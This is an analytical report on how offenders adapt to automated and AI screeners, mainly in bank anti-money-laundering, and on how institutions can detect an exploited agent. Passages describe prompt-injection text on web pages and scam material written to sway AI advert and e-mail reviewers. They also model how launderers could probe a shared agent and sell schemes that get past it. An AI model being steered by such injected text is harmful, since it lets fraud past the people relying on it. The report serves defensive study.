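Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture. In their main example, two firms use the same algorithm to rank job applicants. The second firm repeats any mistakes the first has made, whereas if it had used its own judgement, it might have noticed a good applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low. They show that the two firms can make worse choices overall with the shared algorithm, even if it ranks applicants more accurately than either firm could alone. Each firm still has a reason to adopt it.

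Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 language models rating real résumés. When each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, that figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for every firm, so not all of the shared rejections were necessarily mistakes.

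Among the markets that used language models, firms were worst at finding the best applicants when they all shared a single model. They did best when each used the latest model from a different company, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection. Accuracy can therefore matter more than diversity, and a bank can reasonably choose a popular, accurate agent.

For a launderer, the equivalent of an applicant whom every firm rejects is a scheme that every bank misses. Suppose there are ten banks, and each has a 30% chance of missing a particular scheme. If it does, the bank is open to anyone who uses that scheme, and it stays open until someone changes the agent. If the banks' errors are independent, the chance that at least one is open is

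1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

If all ten use the same agent with the same settings, they are either all open or all closed, and the chance that they are open is 30%. Between these extremes, five banks might share one agent and five another:

| Agents in use | Chance that any bank is open | Average number open | Average number open when any are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent agents | 97% | 3 | 3.1 |
| Two, each at five banks | 51% | 3 | 5.9 |
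| One at all ten banks | 30% | 3 | 10 |

The average number of open banks is three in every row. For an offender who has only one scheme and needs only one bank, the shared agent is harder to get past, because seven times in ten no bank is open to him. If he had ten independent banks to choose from, he would almost always find an open one, much as Da Ying Sze found TD Bank after trying many others.

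The shared agent's advantage shrinks if the offender has more schemes. With five unrelated schemes, the chance that the agent misses at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and any scheme it misses works at all ten banks.

The shared agent also makes each test more informative. If the offender has plenty of schemes, he needs an average of 3.3 tests to find one that works at a given bank. With a shared agent, that scheme works at all ten banks, so he doesn't need to test the other nine. With independent agents, he would have to repeat the search at every bank, about 33 tests in total, and he could lose an account each time a test failed. What he learns from a shared agent is also worth more to other criminals, since he can sell them a scheme without knowing where they bank.

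Independent errors help banks more clearly when money passes through several of them, as it often does. If a launderer sends funds through three banks that each miss his scheme 30% of the time, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%, when their errors are independent, but it can be as high as 30% when they use the same agent.

Real banks will fall somewhere between these extremes. Banks that buy the same agent have different customers and see different parts of a payment's route, and the *KYBench* results suggest that different instructions can noticeably change what the same model finds. But the 24 cases that all 14 models failed suggest that buying from different suppliers doesn't make errors independent, which limits what a bank can gain by running several models side by side. No public study measures how often two banks' agents miss the same launderer, so it is unclear which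 row of the table is closest to the truth.

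## Have offenders adapted to automated and AI screening?

The people behind real cases can react to an agent's decisions, while benchmark cases are fixed. Automated screening is much older than AI agents, so there is already some evidence of how people respond to it.

This section grades the evidence for adaptation as observed, inferred or predicted. "Observed" means someone recorded people changing their behavior in response to a screener. "Inferred" means crime figures or a company's own account fit adaptation but also fit other explanations. "Predicted" means the evidence rests only on models, simulations or expert opinion.

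| Field | Screener | Evidence of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Lists of restricted hashtags | Observed |
| Social media | Language models | Predicted |
| Card payments | Rate limits and machine learning | Inferred, mostly from payment firms' reports |
| Adverts and e-mail | Language models | Attempts observed, success not shown |
| Money laundering | Fixed rules and lax banks | Inferred |
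| Money laundering | AI agents | Predicted |

The evidence is generally best for the simplest screeners, which have also been around the longest.

### Misspelled hashtags

In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for several pro-eating-disorder hashtags and put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from communities that promoted eating disorders, made between 2011 and 2014. Users had replaced the restricted tags with misspelled versions, which became more complex over time. The communities that used the misspellings showed 15 to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts contained more about self-harm.

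The restrictions may not have made people 15 to 30% more active. The most committed users may have been the most willing to learn the new spellings, while casual users left. The study had no similar community that Instagram left alone, so it can't separate these effects. The misspellings are still clear evidence that people found a way around the rule.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) looked more closely at the spellings, using more than two million posts. One measure of a misspelling is the number of letters that must be changed, added or removed to correct it. The second tag in the title needs one correction and the third needs two. Over the years, misspellings became more common and moved further from the original. Newcomers used the most extreme ones.

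Stewart and colleagues point out that unusual spelling also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Changing one letter is enough to get a word past a filter that matches exact words, so a user who changes two may be trying to fit in. Some of the later growth in misspellings may therefore have had little to do with Instagram's rules.

Instagram's list was also about as easy to evade as a screener can be. A user could search for a tag and see at once whether Instagram had restricted it, then switch to another spelling with little effort and no penalty. The users weren't criminals and had no money at stake, but they still adapted. The case shows that people will get around a consistent rule when doing so is easy and carries almost no risk, but it is weak evidence of what they will do when a failed attempt means losing a bank account.

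### Coded language and AI moderators

A language model can read a misspelled word about as easily as a person can, so users who want to get past one have to disguise their meaning better. Coded language used to evade moderation is often called "algospeak". According to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), its users need to make a message that a wide audience will understand but moderation software will not.

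Some invented numbers show how this limits them. Suppose a filter that looks for exact words removes 90% of posts that use the plain term. A light disguise gets 60% of posts past the filter, and 90% of readers understand it. A heavy disguise gets 95% past, but only 30% of readers understand it. To find the share of the intended audience that the message reaches, we multiply the two figures:

| Wording | Reach with a word filter | Reach with a language model |
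|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% × 100% = 10% | 10% × 100% = 10% |
| Light disguise | 60% × 90% = 54% | 15% × 90% = 13.5% |
| Heavy disguise | 95% × 30% = 28.5% | 70% × 30% = 21% |

Against the word filter, the light disguise works best, and the user reaches more than half the audience. The language model recognizes most lightly disguised posts, so the user does better with the heavy disguise but reaches only 21% of the audience. In this example, people still adapt to the better moderator, but adapting helps them much less.

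The advantage is smaller if the audience has information that the model lacks. A drug dealer can agree on a code word with 50 regular customers, and the model may be unable to interpret it. But a scammer, or a dealer who wants to sell to strangers, has to use words that strangers understand.

*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) uses language models to play social media users. It divides their choices into "constraint strategies", for getting past the moderator, and "expression strategies", for getting the meaning across. The models are combined with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful attempts, varies them and tries again. Simulations like this can help explain how coded language might develop. But simulated users don't get bored, lose followers or move to a different website, so the results can support predictions about real users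 but don't show what real users do.

### How much do platforms automate?

Real users already face automated moderators most of the time. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In its EU report for the second half of 2025, TikTok says that automated systems, without human review, handled 93.8% of the violating content it acted on. Later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights.

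TikTok's 97.6% accuracy rate means that about 24 in every 1,000 automated decisions against content were wrong. The rate doesn't include violating posts that the system left up, which are the ones that matter for adaptation. It could stay the same even if spammers learned to evade detection completely.

Much of this automation uses older software, but language models are now replacing human reviewers too. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had given language models about half of the review requests that people used to handle. iFeng Tech's *Meta Reported to Be Using AI to Replace Human Reviewers* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, attributes this to unnamed sources and says people still usually handle appeals. Meta planned to have AI do more than 90% of review work for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The News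 International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the change had been "a mess", with AI systems removing posts they shouldn't, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Meta's figures are uncorroborated, and the employees' complaints are mostly about false alarms.

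Both could be right without showing whether offenders have adapted. If Meta ran its tests on posts written before the new systems arrived, the people who wrote them had no reason to disguise them from a language model. A more useful test would repeat the comparison every few months on new posts. If the model's lead over people shrank, that would suggest users were adapting to it. Meta could also compare types of content that it moved to AI early with types that it moved later. This would help separate adaptation from other changes, such as an election, that would probably affect both.

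### Testing stolen cards

Offenders and automated screening have been responding to each other for longer in payment fraud. A criminal who buys stolen card numbers doesn't know which cards still work. In card testing, he tries the numbers at real shops, usually with tiny payments, and keeps or sells those that go through. Each test is a probe, as defined in earlier sections, and he gets the result within seconds. He is mainly testing the card, but he also learns which payments the shop's screening lets through.

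Stripe, a company that processes payments for online businesses, recorded a wave of such attacks between February and August 2022. On the worst day, it blocked more than 20 million attempts. It responded with dozens of new rate limits, which cap how many requests its system accepts in a short period, and with a model trained to recognise card tests. It also cut the time needed to launch an updated model from a day or two to an hour. Stripe says these changes halved the number of attacks that got through.

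The faster updates may matter as much as the better model, because they leave offenders little time to use a weakness they have found. But card testing costs so little that using a weakness for even a few hours may be worthwhile.

In 2025, Stripe reported that it had reduced card testing by 80% over two years, and that a new model had then raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%. That was a relative increase, from 59% to 97%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with a Stripe executive. The share of attacks that Stripe missed therefore fell from 41% to 3%.

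These figures come only from Stripe, which sells the product, and they depend on how it identifies attacks. Card networks don't tell Stripe which payments were card tests, so it has to label them itself. According to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, it does this by combining manual reviews, information about new attacks and analysis of fraud patterns. An attack that Stripe doesn't identify in any of these ways won't count as a miss, so 97% is the detection rate for attacks that Stripe eventually learned about.

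This model also learns from payments instead of text, so it is not a language model in the usual sense. According to eFinancialCareers' *Why employees of fintech Stripe "lurk in the internet's sketchier chat groups"*, Stripe's founders have said that language models "mostly deal with knowledge that changes slowly", which is a problem when fraudsters keep refining their methods. The card-testing record therefore shows how offenders respond to fast automated screening, but not how they respond to an agent that reads a file and writes its reasons.

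### Slower tests and longer waits

Card testers made 22% more test transactions in the second half of 2024 than in the previous six months, but tested only 8% more card numbers, according to Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025). They therefore made about 13% more attempts per card number. Better screening could have forced them to make more attempts, but attempts may also have become cheaper.

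By the first half of 2025, testers were spreading their attempts over many shops so that no single shop saw enough to react. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) says this keeps them under the usual rate limits. If 1,000 shops each see ten odd payments, none has much reason for alarm, but a card network that sees all 10,000 can recognise the attack.

This looks like adaptation to a consistent rule, since an offender who has found a fixed rate limit knows exactly how slowly he must go. However, Stripe added its limits in 2022 and Visa described attacks across many companies three years later, so there is no direct link between the two. Spreading attempts out would also protect a tester from an alert shopkeeper, even without rate limits.

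A better example is fraud with stolen cards that criminals add to a digital wallet on their own phones. Visa calls the stored card a token and defines this type of fraud as fraudulent payments within seven days of the token's activation. In 2024, fraud rates in those seven days fell by 29%, but Visa had noticed criminals waiting a week or more before spending, so it did not treat the fall as a simple success.

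Suppose there were 150 fraudulent payments a month, of which 100 came in the first seven days. If criminals delayed 29 of those until the second week, the official measure would fall by 29% while total fraud stayed the same. Visa suggested that banks treat a token's first payment as risky however long the criminal had waited, which would remove the advantage of waiting. It didn't publish figures for fraud after the seventh day, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to delay rather than less fraud.

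Visa gives another, less convincing example of waiting. It examined card data from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85 to 93% of the accounts to testing attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa concludes that criminals deliberately let stolen cards age until banks and victims stop paying attention. That may be true, but these marketplaces also give away large batches of data as advertising, and sellers have good reason to give away old cards they couldn't sell.

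Some scammers also set up as merchants and take card payments themselves. According to Visa, they pass the entry checks by posing as travel agencies, consultants or government services, with professional websites and documents. Their payments fail unusually often, which should expose them, but the checks on merchants rely on business categories and paperwork. This is similar to the launderer who writes "restaurant" on a form. It is unclear whether the scammers pose as travel agencies because screeners trust them or because customers expect to pay them in advance.

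The most recent figures suggest that defences against card testing are working, at least for now. Visa blocked 13% more separate attacks in the second half of 2025, while losses linked to card testing fell by 16% from a year earlier. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says that attackers are moving their effort to scams, in which they persuade people to pay them. It found nearly $1 billion in attempted scams in those six months.

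A network blocks more attacks when it gets better at recognising them, so the rise in blocked attacks doesn't prove that attacks increased. The move towards scams fits the British figures on authorised fraud, but neither source tracks individual criminals from one crime to the other. National fraud totals can't show how card testing has changed, because they count stolen money and most tests take almost nothing. The main evidence is therefore the companies' own accounts, and the companies have an interest in describing both a serious threat and a successful defence.

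### Scam material aimed at AI reviewers

Researchers have found scam adverts and e-mails that contain material written to sway AI reviewers. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made the first report of a scam page aimed at an AI system that checks adverts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attempt had worked against a system in use. A researcher at Sublime Security told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in e-mails in one week, but added, "We did not see it work."

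Web pages rarely contain text meant to influence AI systems, and most of that text has nothing to do with scams. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, checked 1.2 billion web addresses and found such text on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. Some of it was meant to influence hiring software or to protect a site's content from AI. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, smaller models followed the injected instructions most often, at a rate of up to 8%.

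Google searched an archive of public web pages and found mostly pranks and experiments, with little sign of skilled attacks. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't give the number of cases behind that percentage, and the archive leaves out most social media, where many scam adverts appear. Google expects attempts to become more common and more skilled.

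This is direct evidence that some offenders know AI may review their material and have tried to exploit that, but it is weaker evidence on whether they succeed. If an AI reviewer wrongly approves an advert, the platform's records show an ordinary approval, and an outside researcher who finds the advert can't tell why it was approved or whether an AI reviewed it. Searches for these attempts also rely on recognising the text, so they are more likely to find clumsy ones.

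A low success rate could still be enough if scammers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a scammer who made nine would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. But the 8% doesn't come from tests on advert reviewers, and a model that rejects a text once will probably reject a copy of it too. Each failed attempt would also give the platform another chance to recognise the scammer.

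### Why silence about launderers is weak evidence

Most of the evidence on how money launderers adapt concerns rules and people. Da Ying Sze tried many financial institutions before settling on TD Bank, which shows that launderers notice which banks are lax. The case that launderers will adapt to AI agents rests on the models, on what happened with other offenders, and on how much money launderers have at stake.

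The lack of public cases doesn't show that offenders haven't adapted. Suspicious activity reports are secret, banks don't publish examples of laundering they failed to notice, and a launderer who has found a blind spot has good reason to keep quiet. A bank that discovers the problem has little to gain from announcing it, and may have trouble telling whether the launderer deliberately exploited the agent or just got lucky.

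How much silence should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to hear about a problem if there were one. Say we start by thinking it equally likely that launderers are exploiting banks' agents and that they are not. If they are, suppose there is a 5% chance that a case would have become public by now. The probability that they are exploiting the agents, given that we have heard nothing, is

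(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 49%

So silence reduces the probability by only about one percentage point. For spam on a social network, where users can see the results, the chance of hearing about it might be 80%. The same calculation then gives a probability of 17%, so silence would be quite good evidence that nothing was wrong.

The 5% is a guess, but there are reasons to think it is low. TD Bank stopped adding monitoring rules in 2014, and the full story became public only when it pleaded guilty in 2024. Most banks that use AI agents have had them for a much shorter time. If launderers began exploiting one of these agents this year, the first public account might not appear until the 2030s, in a court document.

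The lack of reported cases is equally weak evidence that launderers *are* exploiting the agents. Someone who treats every missing case as proof that criminals hide well can never learn that the agents work. It is reasonable to leave the probability about where it was and look for evidence inside the banks.

### Do offenders understand the screener?

Much of what looks like adaptation could happen without anyone understanding how the screener works. Offenders constantly vary their methods because they copy friends, run out of stolen cards or get bored. Methods that get past the screener stay in use even if nobody knows why they work, as with the launderers who happened to use restaurants as cover. Other offenders may then copy those methods. The genetic algorithm in the language simulation finds successful disguises in much the same way.

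Khodayari and colleagues found that most of the text aimed at AI systems came from a few templates, which suggests that people were copying it from one another. Recorded Future, a security company, says that card testers rotate through predictable routines and that a single kit was behind 26% of the infections that steal card details from online shops. Offenders who were studying each shop's screening would probably vary their methods more. Their consistency also makes them easier to catch, because a defence that recognises the kit works against everyone who uses it.

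The Instagram newcomers are harder to classify because they may have chosen extreme misspellings to avoid moderation, or they may have copied the tags they saw when they joined. Researchers could test this by comparing how often people misspelled restricted tags and similar tags that Instagram left alone. If people misspelled both equally often, avoiding moderation was probably not the main reason.

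Tracking individuals also helps show whether people have adapted. Suppose a platform blocks a phrase that 1,000 accounts were using, and a month later 500 accounts use a disguised version. If most of the 500 were among the original 1,000, people have switched in response to the block. If all 500 are new, the original users may have given up while others copied a method that happened to work. But the new accounts could also belong to the original users under new names, so this test works better for honest users than for spammers.

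Criminals who wait more than a week before using a stolen card are probably closer to understanding the screener. Waiting delays their profit and gives the victim time to cancel the card, so the habit is less likely to match a screening rule by chance. But one criminal may have worked out the reason for waiting, and many others may have followed his instructions.

Offenders who understand a screener find its weaknesses faster, but the institution loses just as much when offenders find them by chance. Suppose one method in 200 gets past a screener, and offenders choose methods at random. A spammer who makes 1,000 attempts a day would succeed about five times on the first day. A launderer who risks one new account a month should expect to wait 200 months, or nearly 17 years, for a success. Blind trial and error is therefore a serious threat to a social network but a minor one to a bank, unless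 launderers pool their results. A hundred launderers who did so could expect to find a working method in about two months, if they could tell which accounts the bank had reported and which it had cleared.

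## How would an institution notice that its agent is being exploited?

If a bank's agent misses a type of crime, the bank accumulates closed cases that look innocent, and it may use those cases to decide what to look for next.

### How a blind spot confirms itself

The vendor Unit21 sells investigation agents, which review alerts, and "detection agents", which suggest changes to the rules that raise those alerts. According to Unit21's *How AI Agents for Financial Crime Run the Full Compliance Lifecycle*, the detection agents look for patterns in completed investigations, including those done by AI. If a rule raises too many false alarms about businesses, for instance, the detection agent may suggest a higher threshold or an exclusion. Unit21 calls this "a compounding loop that gets smarter over time".

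Mistakes can compound too. Suppose a rule raises 1,000 alerts a month about restaurants, 40 of those alerts concern launderers, and the investigation agent closes all 1,000.

1. The bank's records now show 1,000 false alarms a month and no crime.
2. The detection agent recommends excluding restaurants from the rule.
3. The bank tests the change on a year of past alerts. It removes 12,000 apparent false alarms and loses no known launderer, because the files list all 480 launderers' alerts as innocent.
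4. The bank adopts the change. Restaurants stop raising these alerts, so there are no longer even closed cases to re-examine.

A careful manager could approve excluding restaurants, since all the available evidence supports it. Human analysts' mistakes can create the same feedback loop, but if half the analysts had escalated restaurants, the records would have contained some launderers and the exclusion would have looked riskier.

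In an order announced in May, the American regulator OCC (2026) found that faults in an automated triage system's logic, data and methodology had led Community Federal Savings Bank to close alerts that needed further review. The *Consent Order* adds that the bank's internal auditor missed weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering controls. The bank, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, had to hire an independent consultant to look for activity it should have reported. The order doesn't say whether the system used a language model or whether criminals had taken advantage of it.

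### Why tests on past cases miss adaptation

If launderers start posing as restaurants, as in the first section's example, an accuracy test on last year's cases won't show it. The share of launderers that an agent misses is

share missed = s₁ × m₁ + s₂ × m₂ + …

where each s is the share of launderers who use a particular disguise and each m is the share of those launderers that the agent misses. When launderers switch to a disguise that the agent usually misses, the total rises, but a test on old cases still uses the old shares.

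That would be true even with a perfect answer key. A bank's own key may also count the missed launderers as correctly closed.

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a key can be. The researchers simulated a food delivery company in New York, so they knew which couriers were stealing orders. In the first half of the year, the company's risk software warned 659 couriers. The software removed 203 of them, nearly all thieves, but 254 of the 456 it kept were also thieves. The researchers then asked AI agents to find the thieves among 308 couriers whom the software warned in the second half of the year but did not remove.

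GPT-6 Astra trained several models on the company's earlier decisions, which it treated as correct. On past cases set aside for testing, it could tell a supposed thief from a supposedly honest courier 93% of the time. But it caught none of the 78 thieves it was looking for. It had learned to recognise the kind of thief the software already caught, and the software had removed those thieves from the list.

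The instructions had pointed the model towards the old decisions. With shorter instructions that didn't mention them, the same model checked delivery records against the destination buildings and caught 40 of the 78 without removing an innocent courier. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the old decisions may not explain the whole difference.

A high success rate among the cases a system flags isn't much more reassuring. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The share of alerts worth investigating rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The system therefore found about 269 suspicious accounts a month instead of 129, but these figures don't include the mules it never flags.

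### Checking closed cases at random

To find out what its agent misses, a bank can re-review a random selection of closed cases, whatever the agent thought of them. This doesn't make the agent's first decision any less predictable, but it gives every closed case some chance of a second look. If a share p of closures is wrong and reviewers always recognise the mistakes, the chance that n checks find at least one is

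1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To find one with probability C, the bank needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The second formula appears in OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners. It gives these results:

| Closures that are wrong | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.02%, or 20 in 100,000 | 6% | About 15,000 |

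The last row could describe a large bank that closes 100,000 alerts a month, 20 of them about launderers using one gap. At the earlier estimate of $10 to $30 for reviewing an alert, checking 15,000 of them would cost at least $150,000 a month, while checking 300 would cost at most $9,000. By checking 300 every month, the bank would have about an even chance of finding a case within a year, if the gap stayed the same size.

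The number of closures a bank checks matters much more than the percentage. Berkovic, in *AML Quality Assurance*, an article from the agent vendor Sphinx, points out that reviewing 5% of alerts is too little when there are 200 and wasteful when there are 500,000. He also notes that no US regulator sets a minimum sample. A bank that finds no mistakes in 300 checks can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%, but with 100,000 closures a month, it could still miss nearly 1,000 launderers each month.

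Random re-review is more likely to reveal a gap when many offenders use it. At the imaginary bank from the first section, which closed about 16,700 alerts a month, 300 checks would find about one mistake before launderers began posing as restaurants and about eight afterwards, nearly all involving restaurants. A small group that keeps its method to itself could go unnoticed for years, but if it sells the method widely, the bank will probably find out soon.

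All this depends on reviewers recognising launderers. If they recognise only half, the bank needs twice as many checks. They may do much worse if they rely on the file the agent prepared. Berkovic recommends that people who can't see the original decision reinvestigate some alerts, and that several reviewers assess the same cases to see how often they disagree.

Reviewers also raise false alarms, about three in 300 checks if they suspect 1% of innocent customers. At the large bank, the same checks find a real launderer only once in about 17 months. One suspicious restaurant is therefore a reason to look at more restaurants, but it doesn't prove that anyone has exploited the agent.

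Re-reviewing closed alerts can't reveal activity that never raised an alert. According to Berkovic, a faulty spreadsheet at UBS Financial Services undercounted foreign currency transfers for about two years, so hundreds of transactions raised no alert. Re-reviewing alerts would also miss activity at the restaurants that the bank excluded from its rule, so the bank would have to sample their accounts directly.

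### Choosing where to check

Stratified sampling divides closures into groups and takes a random sample from each. Suppose the large bank has 50 groups of 2,000 closures, and all 20 launderers are in the restaurant group. If the bank spends its 300 checks on restaurants, the chance of finding at least one launderer rises from 6% to 96%. But if it doesn't know where to look and spreads the checks evenly, each group gets six and the chance is still 6%.

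Dividing the cases therefore helps only if the bank guesses well which groups need more checks. Extra checks on cash businesses would help if launderers used restaurants, but they would leave fewer checks for dentists, and launderers who knew this might pose as dentists. Grouping by trade also fails if launderers disguise payments with a phrase in the description that works for any trade.

An institution can also check the cases that its agent is least certain about. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) cites research in which this helped models adapt to small changes, while random checks worked better when the change was far from what the models had learned. An agent may be quite confident about the cases in its blind spot, so checking only the uncertain ones could miss them.

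*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers can learn the wrong signs of fraud if they investigate only the most suspicious claims. It suggests choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for those that look more suspicious. Every claim then has some chance of being investigated, but if the agent rates a restaurant at 0.1% and a jeweller at 10%, the jeweller is 100 times as likely to be checked. A bank looking for blind spots also needs some checks that ignore the agent's ratings.

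### Exploratory checks in customs

Customs offices also have to divide their inspections between goods that look suspicious and goods they know little about. Kim, Mai and colleagues studied this problem with the World Customs Organization and its partner countries in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (2020). They used several years of records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports, so the records showed which declarations were fraudulent.

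They then simulated a customs office that gradually cut its inspections to 10% of imports. Each week, a model chose which goods to inspect, then updated itself using only the results of those inspections. Under pure targeting, it always chose the most suspicious goods. Under the mixed approach, it used 90% of inspections on suspicious goods and 10% on exploratory checks. Once inspections had fallen to 10% of imports, the exploratory checks covered 1% of all imports.

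The table shows the extra duty recovered, as a share of the most that anyone could have recovered with the same number of inspections:

| Country | Pure targeting | With 10% random checks | With the best exploratory method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| N | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| T | 16% | 57% | 58% |

The best exploratory methods favoured goods that the model was unsure about and that differed from one another. They did only slightly better than choosing at random.

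In country T, pure targeting kept selecting the same importers. Over five years, it inspected goods from only 1,392 importers, while the exploratory checks in the mixed approach reached 8,744. Only about 6% of the exploratory checks found fraud, but the model learned from them where else to target inspections. With the same total number of inspections, the mixed approach found more than twice as many frauds as pure targeting.

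One importer had made 59 declarations, eight of them fraudulent, before anyone inspected his goods. An exploratory check then caught a small fraud, and the updated model later caught larger ones. In the simulation, the mixed approach inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud, while pure targeting inspected only 74 of them.

The best share of exploratory checks varies. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth country and used a different targeting model. The best share was 20% in the new country, 10% in country T, and zero in M and N. The paper also tested a system that adjusts the share automatically. In country T, this system recovered 13.2% of the possible revenue from new importers, compared with 1.1% for pure targeting, but in M and N it did worse overall than pure targeting. Exploratory checks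 can therefore protect against change, but they lose some revenue even when nothing changes.

These results are strong evidence that exploration helps when trade changes, but weaker evidence that it stops people who study the inspectors, because the importers in the records faced nearly complete inspection and couldn't react to the simulated policy. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* (Soemers et al.) simulated fraudsters who changed their behaviour to avoid detection. Its system, which also explored, outperformed commonly used models that don't keep learning.

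A bank should expect to learn less from each check than a customs office does, because a customs officer can open a box and see what is inside, while a bank reviewer may never find out whether a customer was laundering money.

### Other warning signs

A bank can also watch for a sudden rise in one kind of closed case. The large bank closes about 2,000 restaurant cases a month, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 45, so 20 extra launderers wouldn't stand out. An extra 450 would, but a busy Christmas season could also cause a noticeable rise. If the bank investigates every group that rises more than two standard deviations above its average, it can expect about one false alarm a month across its 50 groups by chance.

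Software that compares new cases with old ones has a similar problem. Researchers use "virtual drift" for a change in the mix of cases and "real drift" for a change in how likely a given kind of case is to involve a crime. It would be virtual drift if more honest restaurants opened, and real drift if the number of restaurants stayed the same but more of them laundered money. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) notes that real drift is very hard to detect without knowing the right answers for at least some cases. Mai and colleagues' measure of change in customs data tended to rise when pure targeting did worse, but it accounted for only about 30% of the variation in performance in country T and 5% in the new country.

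Another possible sign is a cluster of cases that the agent only just clears. Banks already look for similar clusters just under the thresholds of their rules, a practice the vendor Sardine calls below-the-line testing. If an agent gives each case a risk score, the bank can also look for clusters just below the score that leads to escalation. Honest customers' transactions cluster too, for example at a cash machine's withdrawal limit, so the bank should check whether the cluster existed before it introduced the agent.

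Most cases that fit a very unusual pattern can still be innocent. In another *Argo-Bench* task, agents looked for restaurants that were colluding with customers on false refunds. Refunds stood out at 98 restaurants, but 72 of these were innocent and had careless kitchens and loyal customers. In 11 of 16 runs, two leading models froze payments to all ten of the colluding restaurants they were meant to find, along with 50 to 71 innocent ones.

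A bank can plant test cases, for which it knows the right answer because it wrote the file. It could take a convicted launderer's file, change "jeweller" to "restaurant" and see whether the agent now closes the alert. Closing it might be correct, since large cash deposits are more normal for a restaurant. A genuine failure shows that offenders could exploit the agent, but not that any have, and the bank can test only the disguises it thinks of.

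Police requests and warnings from other banks can reveal disguises that nobody at the bank had thought of. If restaurants make up 2% of closed cases but three of the next ten police requests about closed cases involve restaurants, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in 1,000. However, all three requests might come from one investigation, and the customers might be witnesses or victims. Requests and warnings can also arrive years late.

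The bank could instead run a second, different screener on the closed cases and review those it flags. Suppose it flags 5% of the large bank's innocent customers and 12 of the 20 launderers. Nearly all of the roughly 5,000 flagged cases would be false alarms. But 300 random checks among them would have a 51% chance of finding at least one launderer, compared with 6% for 300 checks among all closures. If the second screener misses the same launderers as the first, it flags none of the 20, and the chance of finding one among the flagged cases is zero.

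## Can a screener be made harder to predict, and at what cost?

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to set up one checkpoint a day on the roads into the airport and leave it in place until evening. They rotated through the roads in a fixed order, so anyone who watched long enough could predict the next location. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that randomizes the schedule. A bank could borrow several ideas from its design for an AI agent.

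### Weighted dice at the airport

ARMOR doesn't give every road the same odds, because some roads lead to more valuable targets. Suppose police have one checkpoint for two roads. An attacker who gets through gains 9 on the main road and 3 on the side road, and gains nothing if police stop him. If police toss a coin, he takes the main road and expects 4.5. If they watch the main road with probability p, he expects

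main road: 9 × (1 − p)

side road: 3 × p

Police do best when the attacker expects to gain the same amount on either road, which happens at p = 75%. The attacker then expects 2.25, half as much as before, and police need no extra staff.

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the real calculation, which also allows for traffic and for several types of attacker. It assumes that each type has watched the police long enough to know the odds and then picks the best road. In one of the paper's examples, police have two checkpoints for three locations, of which A and B matter most. ARMOR might choose A and B together 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time, so police cover A and B 85% of the time each and the third location 30%.

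The evaluations are less conclusive than the mathematics. On one Friday, three dog teams following ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37, while six teams assigned with equal odds scored −1.47. But those scores depend on the same target values and imaginary attackers that ARMOR used to make the schedule. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) warn in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that changing those values can alter the best schedule arbitrarily, although quadrupling the harm from successful attacks made little difference. In laboratory games they describe, people played for money against the schedules. ARMOR beat equal odds in every version, but terrorists might behave differently from the players.

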